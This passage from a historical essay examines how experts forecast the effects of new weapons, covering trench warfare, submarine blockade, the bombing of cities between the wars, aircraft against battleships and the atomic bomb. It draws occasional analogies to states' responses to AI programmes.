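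This made some sense, because deadlier fire takes more courage to walk into, but courage doesn't reduce the fire. In Bloch's example, a timid force of 400 might turn back after losing 100 men, while a brave one would press on, lose 336 and arrive with 64, too few to take the trench. If the attackers' own guns halved the defenders' fire, 232 would arrive. Some officers understood well that attackers needed this supporting fire. The French colonel Jean Colin wrote that the final charge works only after fire has inflicted the losses that shake the enemy's morale. *Nelson's history of the war*, a wartime British account, quotes him and says that the Allies' textbooks all taught this doctrine but their armies all fell short of it to some extent. Bailey also criticises the armies, which he thinks neglected the most obvious lessons about organising and applying physical force because of their preoccupation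 with morale.

### Two wars that could support either side

In the South African War of 1899–1902, Boer riflemen firing from cover shot down British troops making frontal attacks. Bloch saw this as proof of his theory and lectured on it to British officers at the United Service Institution in London in 1901. Edwin Mead, an American peace campaigner who wrote an introduction to Bloch's book, says Bloch beat the officers on every technical point, but Mead was an admirer. According to Mead, Bloch concluded from the war that one man in defence was a match for ten in attack, that volunteers were as good as regulars, and that cavalry and artillery were rapidly becoming useless. He was badly wrong about artillery, which caused more casualties in the First World War than rifles did, and any officer who doubted him on that point was right.

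The British army did learn from the Boer War. Jones (2009) argues in *The Influence of the Boer War* that its lessons became the basis of infantry, artillery and cavalry tactics and shaped how the army fought in the early battles of 1914. Even the cavalry replaced their short carbines with a longer-range rifle and added fighting on foot to their doctrine. Badsey (2007) argues that historians who portray senior cavalry officers as reactionaries have relied on a partisan account of the war. However, better tactics for the opening battles did not prepare the army for four years of siege warfare.

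The Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 was harder to interpret. Japanese infantry suffered terrible losses attacking trenches, barbed wire and machine guns, but they took the positions, and Japan won the war in about a year and a half. An officer could reasonably conclude that attacks still worked for troops willing to accept heavy losses. Bloch had died in 1902, but had he lived, he could have pointed to the revolution that broke out in Russia before the fighting ended. Officers who preferred the Japanese example were using real evidence, but they chose the part of it that left them a role.

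### Submarines and merchant ships

Bloch had noticed that Britain grew only enough grain to supply its bread for three months of the year. He told Stead that a single enemy cruiser on a trade route would send food prices up enormously, though he thought no one could hope to blockade the British ports. By 1914 two very different men believed that submarines could blockade them.

In February 1914 Lord Fisher, the retired admiral who had led the Royal Navy as First Sea Lord, gave the Prime Minister, Herbert Asquith, a memorandum on submarines. Extracts from it are at the Churchill Archives Centre. In May he sent Asquith another, for the Committee of Imperial Defence, the government's main forum for war planning. The archive's catalogue lists its subjects as attack from overseas, the Channel Tunnel and the protection of British shipping. The same month he wrote to Winston Churchill, the minister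 in charge of the navy, that Germany was building submarines in earnest, and advised him to drop one battleship and build 20 submarines instead.

Fisher's views reached the top of the government but perhaps not the bodies that planned for war. According to Hansard, the official record of Parliament, MPs asked on 5 March 1918 what had become of his warnings. Andrew Bonar Law, answering for the government, said that Fisher had written a memorandum early in 1914 and that, as he understood it, Asquith and Churchill had received it personally. It had not gone to the Board of Admiralty or the Committee of Imperial Defence. Some of the navy's leaders knew something of his views, however, because on Christmas Day 1913 Churchill had sent three Sea Lords, the admirals on the Board, a minute about a paper by Fisher on submarines.

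Accounts of the exchange usually have Churchill replying that no civilised power would use submarines to sink merchant ships. The historian Christopher Bell, as summarised by the International Churchill Society (2014), finds that Churchill increasingly looked to submarines to protect British interests in the Mediterranean while still relying on battleships against Germany. He rated submarines fairly highly but doubted that anyone would use them against merchant ships. Rear-Admiral Reginald Bacon, who had helped design Britain's early submarines, took a similar view in 1914, calling attacks on commerce barbarous and also impolitic, because they might bring neutral countries into the war.

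The other prophet was Sir Arthur Conan Doyle, the creator of Sherlock Holmes. His story "Danger!" appeared in the *Strand Magazine* in July 1914. According to *Danger! Conan Doyle and the Submarine* (1996), he wrote it after leading naval men and editors had seemed to ignore his warnings. In the story, as the BBC's *Arthur Conan Doyle's eerie vision of the future of war* recounts, Norland, a small country at war with Britain, sends eight submarines against ships carrying food. British forces occupy Norland's ports, but within weeks starving crowds are rioting in British towns and the government has to accept an armistice.

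British readers had some reason to dismiss fictional warnings of war. In 1903 Erskine Childers had imagined a German raid on England, and in 1906 William Le Queux had imagined a full invasion, but neither attack came. *Imagined War*, from 1914-1918-online, quotes a comic version in which the country lies "beneath the heel of nine invaders".

### What the experts doubted

The *Strand* printed comments by naval experts alongside the story, and the eight abridged in the Weekly Dispatch's *Stolen Blockade Plan* (1915) express a range of views. Retellings often quote Admiral Penrose Fitzgerald, who did not think that any civilised nation would torpedo unarmed and defenceless merchant ships. But three of the eight writers accepted the danger. Frank Bullen, who wrote about the sea, called it "eminently probable", Admiral Seymour thought submarines could do such things with very good luck, and the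 naval writer Arnold White agreed that the food supply was Britain's weak point.

Four doubted the technology, at least on the scale of the story. Admiral Domvile thought submarines couldn't stay at sea for so long without refuelling. Admiral Kennedy expected a few daring crews to do a lot of damage before the navy wiped them out, but not to stop all of Britain's imports. Fred Jane, editor of the reference book *Fighting Ships*, thought submarines could not yet do so much. He also wanted crews who sank neutral ships hanged without trial, which is a threat rather than a prediction that it would never happen. Admiral Henderson said the job would need many more submarines, and that nobody would sink neutral vessels because no nation would permit it. Only Henderson and Penrose Fitzgerald firmly predicted what states would refuse to do.

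That prediction failed within about seven months. Under the rules of the time, a warship could stop and search a merchant ship, and take it into port if it carried supplies for the enemy, but not sink it. A submarine could hardly follow these rules, because it had no spare men to sail a captured ship to port and an armed merchant ship could destroy it on the surface. On 18 February 1915 Germany began treating the waters around Britain as a war zone in which it would destroy every British merchant ship.

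The technical doubts lasted longer, and Doyle himself came to share them. He told the Weekly Dispatch that there would have been real danger if the war had come five years later. He called the actual German blockade "murderous and unscrupulous but futile". He was wrong about the timing too. According to the BBC, the Allies and neutral countries lost 1,845,000 tons of ships to German submarines in the three months from February 1917, an average of 615,000 tons a month. April, the worst month of the war, was well above that average. By some estimates at the time, Britain had only a few weeks' worth of food. Convoys, in which merchant ships sailed together under escort, then reduced the losses, and Britain survived. It was the Royal Navy's blockade of Germany, imposed mainly with surface ships, that helped decide the war.

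The experts made both kinds of mistake, but not to the same degree. The technical sceptics were right that eight submarines couldn't starve Britain and that the boats of 1914 were inadequate, though anyone who took this as a lasting reassurance was wrong by 1917. The men who relied on civilised restraint were wrong almost at once, although fear of the neutrals did restrain German leaders for a time. In May 1915 a submarine sank the liner *Lusitania*, killing almost 1,200 people, 128 of them American, and the outrage soon led Germany to limit its attacks. It did not return to sinking all merchant ships bound for Britain until February 1917, after its leaders had decided that starving Britain was worth the risk.

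They mistakenly treated peacetime restraint as a fixed trait of a country. Their mistake is a reason to doubt the claim that no government would ever attack a rival's AI programme. But Germany broke the rule during a desperate war, so its conduct is much weaker evidence about what a government at peace would do.

### The four questions

| | Rifles, artillery and trenches | Submarines against merchant ships |
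|---|---|---|
| Who foresaw it? | Bloch, sixteen years ahead. Many officers knew the same facts but planned for a short war. | Fisher and Doyle, only months ahead. |
| How well did it perform? | Very well in defence, until attackers improved their methods in 1917–18. | Too weak to starve Britain in 1915 and close to doing so in spring 1917, before convoys. |
| How did it affect the conduct of war? | It produced years of siege warfare in the west. | It made merchant ships, including neutral ones, ordinary targets. |
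| How did it affect the likelihood of war? | It didn't prevent war, as Bloch had hoped. Its effect on the decisions of 1914 is disputed. | There is no sign that it influenced the outbreak, but it helped bring in the United States. |

These cases don't fit the idea that technologists foresee shocks and specialists miss them. No one in the Royal Navy was more of a specialist than Fisher, Bloch was a financier who relied on soldiers' writings, and Doyle was a novelist who stopped believing his own warning too soon.

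The American case comes closest to a new weapon causing a great power to fight. Germany resumed unrestricted submarine attacks in February 1917, and the United States declared war in April. Submarines had existed for years without provoking a country to go to war. The difference was Germany's decision about how to use them, a danger Bacon had identified before the war began.

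## The bombing of cities between the world wars

In the twenty years after some British admirals dismissed the submarine in 1914, experts on air warfare made the opposite mistake and expected too much of the bomber. Many thought a future war would open with a *knock-out blow*, an air attack on the capital so destructive that the country would have to surrender within weeks.

### The theory

Giulio Douhet, an Italian general, gave the idea its best-known form in *The Command of the Air* (1921). He reasoned that armies stuck in trenches could hardly reach the enemy's cities, but aircraft could fly over the front. He thought the sky was too big to guard, so the defender's fighters would usually be in the wrong place. Douhet concluded that a country should spend its money on bombers, keep its army and navy on the defensive, and strike first. Its aircraft would destroy the enemy's air force on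 the ground and then attack cities with explosives, fire and gas until the inhabitants forced their government to make peace.

Hugh Trenchard, who led the Royal Air Force through the 1920s, held similar views but put even more weight on morale. He claimed that bombing's effect on morale was twenty times its material effect, though he had no way to measure this. The home-defence plan of 1923 gave the RAF about two bomber squadrons for every fighter squadron. Trenchard also had an institutional motive, since the army and navy wanted their aircraft back and an air force that could win a war alone had a stronger claim to independence.

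Many people with no such motive agreed with him. Both pacifists and militarists had accepted the idea by the 1930s, according to Routledge's summary of Brett Holman's history of it, *The Next War in the Air*.

### Baldwin's warning

On 10 November 1932, Stanley Baldwin, a senior Cabinet minister who had twice been Prime Minister, told the House of Commons that no power on earth could protect the man in the street from bombs, because "the bomber will always get through" (Baldwin, 1932, *A Fear for the Future*).

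Baldwin supported this by calculating the volume of air that defenders would have to search. Bombers would fly at 20,000 feet or more, so the defenders of a large town would have to search sectors of ten to hundreds of cubic miles. A district five miles square has nearly 100 cubic miles of air below 20,000 feet. He asked MPs to imagine such a sector full of cloud and work out how many fighters it would take to catch a few bombers crossing it. The only defence, he said, was to "kill more women and children more quickly than the enemy".

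The debate was about disarmament, and Baldwin wanted governments to consider abolishing air forces. He did not trust a treaty against bombing, since a desperate country would break it. Abolition would require control of civil aviation, because airliners could carry bombs. The Spectator (1932) called the speech a psychological triumph but complained that it left the practical argument unresolved. Baldwin also thought that fear of bombing might deter people from war, but was much more likely to make them want more weapons.

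Baldwin later qualified his famous sentence. In March 1936, according to Hansard's *Air defence*, an MP asked whether new defences had made it untrue, and Baldwin replied only that there had been valuable progress. British scientists had begun secret work on radar the year before. In another exchange, described on Holman's research blog Airminded, he made the much weaker claim that some bombers would always get through, but that a strong air force might make an attacker wonder whether attacking was worthwhile. An air force that loses 5% of its bombers on every raid has only 36% of its original aircraft left after 20 raids, even though 95% of its bombers get through each time.

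### How officials arrived at 600,000 dead

In 1937 the Committee of Imperial Defence wanted to know the cost of compensating civilians for death and injury in air raids. It assumed 60 days of attack and estimated 600,000 killed and 1,200,000 injured. Richard Titmuss reconstructed the reasoning behind such figures in the chapters *The Expected Attack* and *The Expected Consequences* of his official history of wartime social policy (1950).

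The Air Staff, the RAF's central planners, based their estimate of casualties per ton of bombs on 16 German night raids on London in 1917 and 1918. The raids had caused 1,088 casualties, and the planners believed the Germans had dropped 21 tons of bombs. That gave 52 casualties per ton, which they rounded to 50, and they assumed a third of the casualties would die. Two daylight raids had caused 121 casualties per ton, so the planners had not used the highest figure available.

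For the weight of attack, they expected Germany to have 1,710 bombers by April 1939, able to carry 2,250 tons a day. They subtracted a third for attacks on France, which left 1,500 tons, and then allowed for weather, accidents, British fighters and guns, and raids on German airfields. This brought the figure down to 644 tons a day. The committee's total corresponds to slightly less:

600 tons × 60 days × 50 casualties per ton = 1,800,000 casualties

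A third of 1,800,000 is 600,000 dead.

Other departments based their plans on the casualty rate. The Ministry of Health calculated that it might need as many as 2.8 million hospital beds, and in April 1939 it sent local authorities a million burial forms. The Home Office considered mass burials in lime, because coffins would have required 20 million square feet of timber a month.

### Which inputs failed

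German attacks killed about 60,000 civilians in Britain during the whole war and injured some 235,000, according to *Arithmetic of Stress*, a later chapter of Titmuss's history. The usual comparison of 600,000 with 60,000 understates the forecast's error, because the committee expected 600,000 deaths in two months.

| Input | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Start of heavy attack | At the outbreak of war | September 1940, a year later |
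| Weight of bombs | About 600 tons a day | At most 210 tons a day, on average, during the Blitz |
| Casualties per ton | 50 | 15 to 20 in large cities |
| Deaths per ton | About 17 | 4 to 5 in large cities |

The Blitz was the series of raids on British cities from September 1940 to May 1941. The Germans dropped about 57,000 tons of bombs on the United Kingdom by the end of 1941. Even if all of it had fallen in those nine months, the average would have been 210 tons a day. Over the whole war they dropped 71,000 tons, nearly twice the 36,000 in the forecast. The planners had expected more tons a day and far more deaths per ton.

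At 4.5 deaths per ton, 36,000 tons would have killed about 160,000 people. If the weight is also reduced to 210 tons a day, the 60-day total falls to about 57,000. The real toll of any two months was lower still because many bombs fell outside the large cities. The assumed tonnage and death rate were both badly wrong, but the death rate was further off.

Better figures were available before the war. A later official history gave the weight of bombs dropped in the 1917–18 night raids as 24.5 tons. British anti-aircraft shells had caused 130 of the 1,088 casualties, and a rush for a shelter had caused another 28. These corrections reduce the rate to 38 casualties per ton. That is still about double the later rate, partly because 123 casualties, more than a tenth of the total, came from a single incident at a printing works. Sixteen raids were too small a sample to give a reliable rate. The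 rate for the whole country in the First World War had been 16 per ton.

Evidence from the Spanish Civil War at first made officials' casualty estimate less accurate. In March 1938, 42 tons of bombs reportedly caused 3,000 casualties in Barcelona, so the Air Raid Precautions Department raised its estimate to 72 per ton. About six months after first using these figures, the Home Office received data on nearly all the raids on the city during the war. The rate across those raids was 17.2 casualties per ton, almost exactly what British cities would experience. Titmuss could not tell from the files whether the other planners ever saw this figure. The officials had biased their estimate upward by basing it on the most notorious raids.

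Nobody outside the air force was in a good position to object. By 1937 most senior civil officials no longer knew where the figure of 50 had come from, and the Ministry of Health couldn't dispute the Air Staff's estimates. The government had also been unwilling to pay for research into the effects of high explosive. As a result, the planners, who had prepared for corpses and panic, did not foresee how many people would be made homeless. One ton of bombs on a large city damaged or destroyed about 115 houses, and for every civilian killed, 35 people had to leave their homes.

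### What radar, fighters and civilians changed

Radar solved the problem Baldwin had raised about cubic miles, at least by day. Coastal stations sent out radio pulses and timed the echoes, which showed controllers roughly where the bombers were and which way they were heading. The controllers then directed fighters to them by radio, so pilots no longer had to search the sky. New fighters such as the Hurricane and Spitfire were fast enough to catch the bombers. None of this existed in 1932, so Baldwin's claim was reasonable when he made it, but by 1940 it no longer held for daylight raids. Heavy losses pushed the Germans towards night attacks that September.

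At night his argument still largely held. According to an official despatch in The London Gazette (1948), the radar carried by fighters had a range no greater than the aircraft's height, and never more than about three and a half miles, so someone on the ground first had to guide the fighter close to the bomber. In November 1940 the RAF had six squadrons with this equipment, all flying Blenheims, which were too slow and too lightly armed to make full use of it.

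But darkness also hid the target from the bombers. The Butt Report of August 1941 examined photographs from the RAF's night raids on the Continent. Of the aircraft whose crews reported attacking the target, only one in three had come within five miles of it, and over the industrial Ruhr only one in ten. A circle of that radius covers 79 square miles, so many of these crews had missed the town as well as the factory. London was an easier target for German crews because it was huge and close to their bases in France, but the report shows how badly British airmen had misjudged what their own bombers could do. Patrick Bishop's history of the bomber crews, reviewed by the Hoover Institution, finds that RAF plans from 1936 onwards made wildly optimistic assumptions about finding targets and surviving the trip.

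Predictions about how civilians would react were even more wrong. In 1938 a committee of eminent psychiatrists suggested that mental casualties might outnumber physical ones by three to one, which implied three to four million cases in six months. The London police asked for 17,000 soldiers to control the crowds fleeing the city. According to The Spectator's (1950) review of Titmuss, when the raids came, psychiatrists found their consulting rooms deserted, and officials had to coax people to leave the cities. Titmuss found little basis for the fear of mass panic except instinct. Officials knew that up to 300,000 Londoners had sheltered in the underground on one night in 1918, and they took this as a sign of weak nerves, although sheltering there during an air raid seems sensible.

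The bombing of Britain did not fully test the theory, since it came later and was lighter than British planners had feared, and shelters and evacuation saved lives. The bombing of Germany was a much more severe test. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1945), which sent hundreds of investigators into Germany, reports that Allied aircraft dropped almost 2.7 million tons of bombs in the European war. It estimates that the bombing killed at least 305,000 Germans, about half the number that British officials had expected from 36,000 tons. Morale fell, and the investigators believed that the German people would have voted to leave the war if they could have, but most went on working. Arms production tripled under Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and the raids on cities did little to slow it before the autumn of 1944.

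Douhet was right that bombing could make people want peace, but wrong to assume that they could make their government agree. The Survey nevertheless calls Allied air power decisive in western Europe. It attributes much of this to control of the air, support for the armies, and repeated attacks on basic industries and transport, all of which took years and an enormous force. Until the atomic bomb, no country came close to the quick victory through bombing that Douhet had promised.

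### Fear of bombing and the Munich crisis

The forecasts were wrong, but British ministers believed them in September 1938, when Hitler threatened war unless Czechoslovakia gave up the Sudetenland, its largely German-speaking border region. Workmen dug trenches in London's parks, officials handed out gas masks, and hundreds of thousands of people left the capital. At Munich, Neville Chamberlain, the Prime Minister, joined France and Italy in giving Hitler the territory.

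In a 1980 book on the fear of air attack, Uri Bialer made the fullest case that the bomber influenced this decision. According to Airminded's *The Shadow of the Bomber* (2005), Bialer finds that ministers and officials largely shared the public's terror, and that by early 1937 the Committee of Imperial Defence expected a German knock-out blow in any future war. The minutes of the Cabinet meeting of 24 September 1938 support his view. Chamberlain told his colleagues that he had flown up the Thames that morning, imagined a German bomber on the same course, and asked himself what protection he could offer the thousands of homes below. He felt unable to justify a war now to prevent one later.

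Other historians give fear less weight. Peden's *Churchill, Chamberlain and Appeasement* describes A. J. P. Taylor's 1961 argument that Chamberlain cared about the rights of German speakers in Czechoslovakia and was not driven by military weakness or fear of air attack. Later writers emphasised the economic strain of rearmament and the danger of fighting Germany, Italy and Japan at once. On this reading, Chamberlain might have made the same choice even if the bomber had never existed. His remark about the Thames doesn't rule that out, because he may have chosen the argument most likely to persuade his colleagues.

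People who feared bombing still disagreed about policy. In 1934 Winston Churchill warned that air attack would drive three or four million Londoners into the countryside. Yet Airminded's *Tuesday, 27 September 1938* recounts that in the last week of the crisis both he and the Labour leader Clement Attlee wanted Britain to stand firm, Attlee "whatever the risks involved". Britain went to war in September 1939 even though the Air Ministry's estimate of the attack had grown to 700 tons a day. If fear of the bomber alone had kept Britain out of war in 1938, it should have done so again a year later. But by then Hitler had occupied Prague and shown that he wanted more than German-speaking territory, and Britain had more modern fighters and a working radar chain.

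Bialer's case is most persuasive for the years before the crisis. Because the government expected a knock-out blow, it gave the air force priority over the army, and had even the army spend more on anti-aircraft guns than on the force it would send to the Continent. As a result, by 1938 Britain had few troops to help France or threaten Germany. Even if Taylor is right about Chamberlain's motives, an exaggerated fear of bombing would still have narrowed Chamberlain's choices. A shortage of money narrowed them too, so nobody can say how large an army Britain would have had if its officials had expected 17 casualties per ton.

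Munich is good evidence that a mistaken belief about a weapon can affect a crisis, but not that the belief decided the outcome in this case. The belief made Britain more willing to concede, whereas the argument about AI is that a frightened state will attack. The Air Staff was wrong about German intentions as well as the effects of bombs. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey found that Germany had built its air force mainly to support fast campaigns on land. The concession probably lowered the risk of war in September 1938 but may have raised it later, because it gave Germany Czech resources and, some historians think, convinced Hitler that Britain would not fight for Poland.

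### Aircraft against battleships

Many naval officers made the opposite mistake about aircraft at sea. In July 1921 Brigadier General William Mitchell of the US Army's air service had his bombers sink the *Ostfriesland*, a captured German battleship, off the coast of Virginia. He took this as proof that battleships were obsolete. Navy officers objected that the ship had been at anchor, with no crew to fire back, steer or stop the flooding. They were right that the test had been too easy, but this didn't show that a moving ship with a crew would survive.

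The US Navy later ran better tests itself. In its fleet exercise of January 1929, the aircraft carrier *Saratoga* left the main force and launched a surprise mock attack on the Panama Canal. In February 1932, Rear Admiral Harry Yarnell used two carriers to launch a surprise mock attack on Pearl Harbor at dawn on a Sunday. These exercises persuaded some officers that carriers could be an independent striking force, but many others still saw them mainly as scouts and escorts for the battleships. The sceptics had a case in 1929, because umpires also ruled that the defenders had sunk the *Saratoga*. Aircraft were also slow and carried small loads then, but they improved every year, which steadily weakened the sceptics' case.

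The Second World War settled the argument over whether aircraft could defeat battleships. In November 1940 a small force of British biplanes disabled three Italian battleships in harbour at Taranto. On 10 December 1941, three days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, Japanese aircraft sank the battleship *Prince of Wales* and the battlecruiser *Repulse* off Malaya, losing four aircraft. The ships had no air cover, but they were under way and firing back, so the old objection to Mitchell's test no longer applied.

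Mitchell was right that aircraft could sink battleships, but less right about the method. His crews had dropped their bombs in level flight, which rarely hit a moving ship. Torpedoes did most of the damage off Malaya, and dive-bombers sank the Japanese carriers at Midway in 1942. In 1939, RAF bombers had attacked German warships at Wilhelmshaven and only lightly damaged them. An officer who had seen those results could reasonably have doubted Mitchell's method and still have underrated aircraft.

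### The four questions

| | Bombers against cities | Aircraft against battleships |
|---|---|---|
| Who foresaw it? | Douhet and Trenchard foresaw the bombing of cities but greatly overrated its effects. | Mitchell, and a minority of naval officers such as Yarnell. |
| How well did it perform? | Poorly at first. By 1944 it was very destructive, but only in huge numbers. | Poorly in level bombing, and very well with torpedoes and dive-bombers. |
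| How did it affect the conduct of war? | It made cities regular targets and absorbed a large share of war production. | Carriers replaced battleships as the main striking force. |
| How did it affect the likelihood of war? | Fear of it probably made Britain less willing to fight in 1938. | It made the Pearl Harbor plan possible. Its effect on Japan's decision to fight is uncertain. |

Airmen and admirals made opposite errors in the same decades, so neither case supports a general rule that specialists underrate new weapons. Each group tended to believe what favoured its own service, because the airmen wanted to buy bombers and the admirals to keep their battleships. Self-interest explains only part of the error about bombing, since the psychiatrists who expected millions of mental casualties had no stake in the RAF's budget.

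## The atomic bomb and who foresaw its strategic effects

The atomic bomb came close to being the weapon that Douhet had predicted, and physicists were the first to warn governments about it. In August 1939, months after scientists learned that uranium atoms could split and release energy, Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt that the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had largely drafted. It warned that a uranium bomb carried by ship might destroy a whole port, but said such a bomb might be too heavy for an aircraft. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima six years later was light enough for a single aircraft to carry.

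Between 1939 and 1955 people tried to forecast whether the bomb would work, how soon a rival would have one, and how it would change strategy. Several forecasters were right about one of these questions and badly wrong about another.

### What physicists foresaw before Hiroshima

Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls were refugee physicists in Birmingham, and wartime rules on enemy aliens kept them out of secret work such as radar. In the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* (1940), they told the British government that about a pound of uranium-235, the light form that makes up 0.7% of natural uranium, would explode with the force of 1,000 tons of dynamite, and that no shelter could protect large numbers of people from it. They wrote that if Germany had such a bomb, the most effective reply "would be a counter-threat with a similar bomb". They argued that Britain should start at once, even if it never meant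 to use the bomb to attack, because separating the uranium would take months even if all went well.

This was the central idea of nuclear deterrence, although Frisch and Peierls said they did not feel competent to discuss the bomb's strategic value. Some of their technical estimates were far off. A bare sphere of uranium-235 needs about 50 kilograms to explode, roughly a hundred times their figure. They also thought a separation plant might be too small to attract attention. Groves (1945), in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, reported that about 78,000 people lived in Oak Ridge, the town the American government built beside its separation plants, and in its construction camps. These errors did not undermine the strategic argument, which depended only on a bomb being possible. With the right figure for the uranium, though, Frisch and Peierls might not have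 thought a bomb practical in time for the war.

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr learned of the British and American project after escaping from occupied Denmark in 1943. He wanted the two governments to consult the Soviet Union about controlling the bomb before anyone used it. *Bohr Letter to UN* (Bohr, 1950) reprints parts of his wartime memoranda. In July 1944 he warned that without an agreement, any temporary advantage "may be outweighed by a perpetual menace to human security". He thought control would require open science and the inspection of major factories, because each side would suspect the other of secret work. In March 1945 he added that cheaper methods and stronger effects would probably follow very soon.

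Bohr took his case for approaching other nations to Roosevelt and Churchill. They rejected it in September 1944 and ordered enquiries into his activities (Roosevelt and Churchill, 1944, *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal*). Bohr was right that the advantage would be temporary and that secrecy would breed distrust. He also expected other nations to welcome an approach and cooperate loyally, but we cannot check this because the two governments never made one on his terms. Stalin's spies were already reporting on the project, so Stalin would have learned less from an approach than Bohr supposed.

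In June 1945 seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, including Szilard, sent the War Department *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945). They argued that an arms race would begin no later than the morning after the first demonstration of the bomb. Secrecy could not prevent it, because foreign physicists already knew the basic facts. Controlling uranium could not prevent it either, because a country as large as the Soviet Union very likely had some. They also argued that a larger American stockpile would not keep the country safe, since an enemy could hide bombs in American cities and set them all off at once.

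They predicted the arms race correctly. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, the first Soviet test helped prompt NSC 68, a 1950 report that called for massive American military spending. Their other predictions were less accurate. They thought the race would probably end in war, but so far it has not. They doubted that the first bombs would break Japan's will to resist, yet Japan surrendered within days, though historians disagree about how much the bomb and the Soviet attack each contributed. They also thought that if control failed, the United States could protect itself only by scattering its industry and city populations so thinly that no 500 square miles would be worth attacking, which no American government seriously tried.

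These warnings reached senior US officials. Stimson (1945), in *Memorandum discussed with the President*, told Harry Truman in April that it was practically certain the United States could not remain the only country with the bomb indefinitely.

### How strategists responded

Few scholars of war and politics knew about the bomb before 6 August 1945, so it is fairer to judge them on how they assessed it afterwards than on whether they foresaw it.

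Bernard Brodie, a naval historian at Yale, had studied how steam, armour and submarines changed war at sea. In *The Absolute Weapon* (1946), a book he edited, he began with the fact that no defence is perfect. On its best day against German flying bombs, Britain had stopped 97 out of 101, but that would not have been good enough for London if the other four had been atomic bombs. He also argued that a lead in numbers would lose its value. If 2,000 bombs were enough to destroy a country, a side with 6,000 would have little advantage over a side with 2,000. He thought it vital to be able to retaliate after a surprise attack. The American military establishment had existed to win wars, he wrote, but "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them".

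Governments later built their nuclear policies largely on this idea. But Brodie added that armed forces could have almost no other useful purpose, and four years later American troops were fighting in Korea.

Jacob Viner, an economist at the University of Chicago, had arrived at the idea of deterrence even earlier, at a conference in September 1945. He reasoned that if retaliation was certain, neither country would have much reason to attack first, because both would lose their cities within hours. The scientists on the Franck committee had concluded that no other kind of warfare favoured the aggressor so heavily. They and Viner disagreed mainly about whether the victim could still hit back. Viner assumed it could, while the scientists thought American retaliation would be greatly handicapped because aircraft would have to carry bombs to a vast and thinly populated country. Brodie added that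 a government had to take steps to ensure its retaliatory force would survive.

William Borden, a young bomber pilot, had seen a German V-2 rocket fly past his aircraft on its way to England. In *There Will Be No Time* (1946), he argued that the next war would be a duel between missile forces. An attacker would gain little by burning cities while the enemy's rockets could still fire, so it would aim at the rockets first. Countries would therefore put their rockets underground and at sea, and would have to fight with what they had on the first day. By the 1960s both superpowers had missiles in buried silos and submarines, and planners on each side targeted the other's weapons. No such duel has taken place, so Borden's prediction of how one would go is untested.

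Patrick Blackett, a physicist and former naval officer who had analysed military operations for the British government during the war, disagreed with all three about the early bomb. In *Military and Political Consequences of Atomic Energy*, published in 1948, the year he won the Nobel Prize, he compared atomic bombs with the ordinary bombing of Germany, where arms output had risen during some of the heaviest raids. He calculated that it would have taken several hundred atomic bombs to do as much damage as that bombing did, and the Soviet Union was much larger than Germany and harder to reach. He concluded that atomic bombing alone would probably not decide a war between great powers in the next few years, and that armies would still have to fight it.

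Many readers thought he was making excuses for Soviet policy, but American officers privately reached a similar conclusion. In May 1949 a committee under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon studied a plan to drop 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%, but would not by itself force a surrender or keep the Soviet army from overrunning much of Europe.

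### Small stockpiles and the hydrogen bomb

Brodie and Blackett contradict each other less than they seem to, because the number and power of the bombs grew so quickly. The United States had nine atomic bombs in mid-1946, about 50 in mid-1948 and well over 2,000 in 1955. In 1946 it could not have carried out the attack that Brodie's argument assumed. When Blackett published his book, the country still could not have matched the bombing of Germany, by his own calculation. A historian judging the two men in 1948 would have to prefer Blackett, but by 1955 would prefer Brodie.

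The hydrogen bomb widened the gap. The first American device, tested in November 1952, had a yield of about ten million tons of TNT, 500 times that of the 20,000-ton bomb in *The Franck Report*. The radius of blast damage grows roughly with the cube root of the yield, so the area grows with the square of that root:

500^(2/3) ≈ 63

Franck and colleagues expected their bomb to destroy about three square miles. A hydrogen bomb would therefore destroy roughly 190, so an attacker could devastate 500 square miles with three hydrogen bombs instead of about 170 of the older kind. The 1952 device was far too heavy to use as a weapon, but in 1954 the United States tested versions that an aircraft could carry. Scattering the population had been barely practical against the bombs of 1945, and it made even less sense against these.

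The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* reports that the CIA's historians date the first Soviet thermonuclear weapon to August 1953, nine months after the American test. That gap overstates how close the race was, because the Soviet device was much less powerful and used a different design. The Soviet Union first tested a true equivalent in November 1955. Bohr had foreseen stronger effects in 1945, but his readers at the time could not have known whether to expect them in five years or in thirty.

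### Two experts who doubted the machinery

Admiral William Leahy, chief of staff to both Roosevelt and Truman, was one of the few senior officers who knew about the atomic bomb project. In 1945 he told Truman, "The bomb will never go off, and I speak as an expert in explosives." His expertise was in chemical explosives, which release energy by rearranging molecules. An atomic bomb releases energy by splitting nuclei, so his experience with naval ordnance was almost no help in judging whether it would work. He admitted his mistake in his memoirs. By then he had also represented Truman on the body that supervised American intelligence after the war, including its efforts to track Soviet work on the bomb.

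Vannevar Bush, an electrical engineer who had directed American military research during the war, was right to back the atomic bomb. In December 1945, however, he told senators that a rocket able to carry one 3,000 miles and hit its target was impossible and would remain so for many years. He wished the public would leave it out of their thinking. In a 1949 book he added that such missiles would be too expensive and inaccurate, and that atomic bombs were too scarce to put on a rocket that might land miles from its target city.

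Bush's reasoning was sound for 1949 and good advice for planning five years ahead, but the hydrogen bomb made it bad advice for planning fifteen years ahead. A one-megaton warhead has nearly four times the damage radius of a 20-kiloton bomb, so a missile can miss by much more and still destroy its target. The Soviet Union successfully tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957.

### When the Soviet Union would get the bomb

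The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. The forecasts of that date are easier to score than the strategic ones.

| Who | Date of forecast | First Soviet bomb expected | Compared with the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franck and colleagues | June 1945 | Three or four years after the first demonstration | About right |
| Groves | About 1945 | About 20 years | Some 16 years late |
| US central intelligence | October 1946 | 1950 to 1953 | Late by months or years |
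| British Joint Intelligence Committee | July 1948 | January 1951 | Over a year late |
| CIA | July 1948 | Mid-1953, or mid-1950 at the very earliest | Nearly four years late |

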